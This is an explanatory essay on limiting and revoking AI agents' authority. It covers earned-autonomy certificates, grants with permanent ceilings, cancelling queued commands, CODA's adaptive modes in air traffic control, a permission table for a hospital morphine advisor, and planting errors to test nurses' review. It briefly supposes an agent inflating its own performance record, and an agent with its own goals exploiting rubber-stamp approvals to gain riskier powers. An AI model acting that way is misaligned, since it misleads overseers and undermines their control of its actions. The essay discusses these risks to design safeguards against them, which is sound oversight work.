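A ward would need about 30,000 error-free cases to drop the direct check on kidney results, because it must show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the count restarts each time, and a ward that produces 30 summaries a day collects only about 2,700 cases in between. That is enough to show an error rate below 1 in 900, so the ward could never qualify for lighter review this way, however good its advisor was.

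Twelve similar wards using the same version could together collect enough cases in three months. A hospital could also run the new version on old cases with known answers before switching to it. That would test the advisor's accuracy much faster, but it wouldn't show whether nurses still notice the advisor's mistakes when its writing style changes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that set the most autonomy an agent may have with a given model, set of tools and working environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again. Minor updates could go through a faster process, but deciding which updates are minor is difficult. For example, a one-line instruction to keep summaries short might make the advisor leave out a patient's kidney function.

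Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, would settle this when a person first grants authority. Each grant would list the kinds of change it can survive, and any other change would suspend it. The grant would also set a permanent ceiling. If *B* is the set of actions under the ceiling and *P* is the set that the agent's record seems to justify, the agent may take only the actions in both:

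allowed actions = *P* ∩ *B*

Suppose the ward advisor's ceiling allows it to lower morphine doses but not raise them. A good record could move the advisor from recommending reductions to making them, but it would need a new grant from a person to raise a dose, however long its record. A change in the setting can also suspend a grant. If the woman moves to intensive care, the advisor's record on the surgical ward may no longer apply, even though its software is the same.

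An agent often helps to produce its own record, which is a serious problem for any scheme of earned authority. An advisor that writes the notes on how patients responded to its dose changes could make those changes look better than they were. Zhang and Zhang accept this, and prove only that the agent cannot exceed the ceiling on its authority. The proof also assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control sees every action that matters. A hospital should therefore set the ceiling at a level it could tolerate if the record were worthless, and have someone other than the advisor assess the patients.

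Authority can also lapse without an update. In *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, authorisation ends when current performance data no longer support it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that evidence can stop applying when the surroundings change. A trading agent tested in calm markets might lose authority in a crash, even if its software hasn't changed.

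Withdrawing authority also has to stop pending commands. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. If a trading order was approved under version 41 and is still queued when version 42 takes effect, the system rejects it. On the ward, the advisor might announce at 5:55 that it will lower the dose in ten minutes. If the nurse in charge withdraws its authority at 6:00, the pump has to refuse the command at 6:05. Shajari tested the method only in simulated trading, and says the tests do not show that it would prevent harm in other fields.

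### Authority that changes with workload

Authority can also change from minute to minute. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe CODA, an assistant developed by a European project that includes the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). CODA has three modes:

- In Manual, it monitors the traffic and informs the controller.
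- In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval.
- In Proactive-Strong, it takes over a task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto.

CODA rates traffic, the number of pending tasks and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both for the present and for the near future. It estimates mental state from signals such as heart activity and eye movements, and a high rating means the controller needs more support. It then takes a weighted average of each factor's two ratings and uses the highest of the three averages.

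Suppose traffic is medium now and likely to become high, the other two factors are medium, and present and future count equally. Traffic scores 2.5 and the others score 2, so the overall score is 2.5. If Proactive-Light started at 2.25 and Proactive-Strong at 2.75 (invented thresholds), CODA would offer help but wait for approval. Once current traffic was also high, the score would reach 3 and CODA could start taking over tasks, but only if its estimate of the controller's mental state was reliable.

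If authority moves back and forth when people are under stress, they may lose track of who is doing what. Veyrié and colleagues limited CODA to three modes because of this risk. To prevent rapid switching, the mode changes only after the score has stayed past a threshold for a set time, and the threshold for stepping down is lower than the one for stepping up. The screen shows each flight in a column belonging to either the controller or CODA, and announces every change of mode.

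Those measures help with confusion, but CODA still becomes most independent when the controller is busiest and least likely to notice a message and use his veto in time. CODA also leaves Proactive-Strong if it can no longer read the controller's mental state, so a loose sensor could return decisions to him during a traffic peak.

The limits on CODA's tasks protect aircraft better than the veto does. CODA may handle routine work such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, but it may not resolve conflicts or take over any flight involved in a suspected one. It may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. Even when it takes over a task, it may not issue instructions that affect separation. A hospital that copied the idea could let its advisor handle more reminders when the nurse was busy, but should not give it more control over morphine.

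Controllers reviewed CODA's design in three workshops and persuaded the team to remove a third column for unassigned flights. The workshops did not measure workload, response time or missed errors. A companion paper by Bonelli and colleagues (2025) reports preliminary trials with people.

Automation could ask for help before it reaches its limits, instead of tasks being moved back and forth. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg illustrate this in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* with two aircraft on crossing paths that would bring them closer than the required five nautical miles. The automation's most efficient solution is to turn one aircraft right, but that would take that aircraft too close to a neighbouring controller's airspace. The automation can't ask the neighbour for permission, so it consults its own controller early enough to get an answer before the aircraft has to turn.

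It also monitors what the controller is doing and chooses a suitable moment to ask. The controller only has to answer a question about a plan, not take over the flight. If the controller doesn't answer, a longer left turn is an obvious fallback.

Having the automation ask for help avoids the sudden handover that Bainbridge warned about, but only when the automation can detect that it is near a limit. The 737 MAX's MCAS software could not have asked for help this way, because it treated a false reading as true. Nylin and colleagues acted out one scripted scenario in a simulator, with an automated system that doesn't exist yet. The scenario illustrates the idea but does not test whether controllers would respond well.

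### A permission record for the ward advisor

All these schemes need a precise account of what the advisor may do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a general framework for handing tasks to AI agents, in which authority, responsibility and accountability are transferred together and each party's role is clear. *AESP* (2026) lists nine elements of the framework, including tool access, monitoring and a way to undo actions, and notes that the framework does not specify an implementation.

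Other proposals are closer to something a hospital could install. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a person issues one named agent a digitally signed credential, for example authorizing it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The credential expires automatically, and the person can revoke it sooner. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds conditions on the use of authority, a limit on how far one agent may pass it on to others, and grants that several people must approve.

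Here is what such a record might contain for the advisor that looks after the woman with the morphine pump. The figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | Ward advisor, version 4.2, for this patient on this ward |
| May read | Live breathing rate, oxygen level and heart rate; pump settings; blood results and drug chart from this stay |
| May not read | Old psychiatric notes; letters from outside the hospital |
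| May keep | Vital signs for 24 hours |
| May do at once | Stop the pump if breathing falls below 6 breaths a minute, and call the nurse |
| May do unless the nurse objects | Lower morphine to no less than 1 milligram an hour, ten minutes after an alert |
| May only recommend | Any increase, or a change of drug |
| Condition | Every reading behind a change is less than one minute old |
| May pass on to other software | Nothing |
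| Approved by | The ward's senior doctor and its lead pharmacist, jointly |
| Expires | After 30 days |
| Ends sooner | On any software change, when the patient leaves the ward, or when the nurse in charge switches it off |
| Log | Readings used and their times; every alert, objection and command; the dose the pump reports afterwards |

The pump and the records system, not the model, should enforce these entries. The log includes the dose reported by the pump because a command alone doesn't prove that the dose changed. When the advisor's authority ends, it should announce this and go back to recommending. Otherwise a nurse who is used to the advisor lowering the dose might wait for it to do so.

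A signed record proves who allowed an action but doesn't show that the decision was wise. The senior doctor and the pharmacist may approve a renewal every month without looking at the log. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this rubber-stamping as an open problem and says an agent with its own goals might exploit it to get riskier actions approved. A short expiry can make the problem worse, since people who sign more often may read less. Renewal would mean more if it depended on a figure from the log, such as how many of the advisor's mistakes the nurses caught.

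### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Veyrié and colleagues, citing Kirwan (2025) among others, say that a display should show what the assistant can do, how certain it is and why it is acting, so that controllers rely on it appropriately. They also want evaluations to cover people's errors, workload, awareness and teamwork. A hospital or control centre could measure appropriate reliance by planting known errors in the advisor's work and counting how many of them staff catch. Airports already test screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

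On the ward, software could deliberately replace 1 in 100 morphine recommendations with a wrong one. If the nurse rejected it, the software would record a catch. If he pressed "approve", the software would block the command, show him the correct recommendation and record a miss. Planted errors should never appear in urgent advice, where even a few seconds' delay could cause harm.

Planting errors produces results far sooner than waiting for real mistakes. If an advisor makes 30 recommendations a day and is seriously wrong once in 10,000, it takes more than 36 years to collect 40 real errors. Planting an error in 1 of every 100 recommendations would yield 40 in about four and a half months. If nurses caught 32 of them, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%.

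The hospital can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors nurses missed. Suppose another advisor is wrong more often, and nurses catch 8 of its real errors over the same period. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, there were probably about 10 in all, so they missed about 2. Without the planted errors, the hospital could not estimate how many were missed.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. A dose ten times too high is easy to spot, and a test full of such mistakes would overstate how well the nurses catch errors. Using the advisor's past mistakes would be more realistic. Some planted errors should also be omissions, such as a summary with the kidney result removed. Omissions are harder to plant safely, because a nurse may act on a summary without pressing any button that would trigger a correction, so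 they are better suited to training sessions.

Planting errors also keeps reviewers alert, so the audit is a safeguard for as long as it continues. If the hospital measures a catch rate of 80% and then stops planting errors, it can't assume that the rate will stay the same.

Bainbridge's warning that people stop trusting a computer that fails on purpose applies here too. The software can reduce this distrust by revealing each planted error as soon as the nurse has responded, so that he doesn't blame the advisor for it. Nurses may still resent being tested, especially if managers use the results to discipline them, so the hospital would do better to report results for the whole ward than for each nurse.

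If nurses caught only 30% of wrong recommendations, their approval would be a weak safeguard, and the hospital should not rely on it when deciding what the advisor may do. The hospital could reduce the number of recommendations so that nurses had time to check each one, or stop the advisor from recommending the riskiest changes. If it then repeated the audit and the catch rate had risen to 80%, it would have evidence for restoring some of the advisor's authority.
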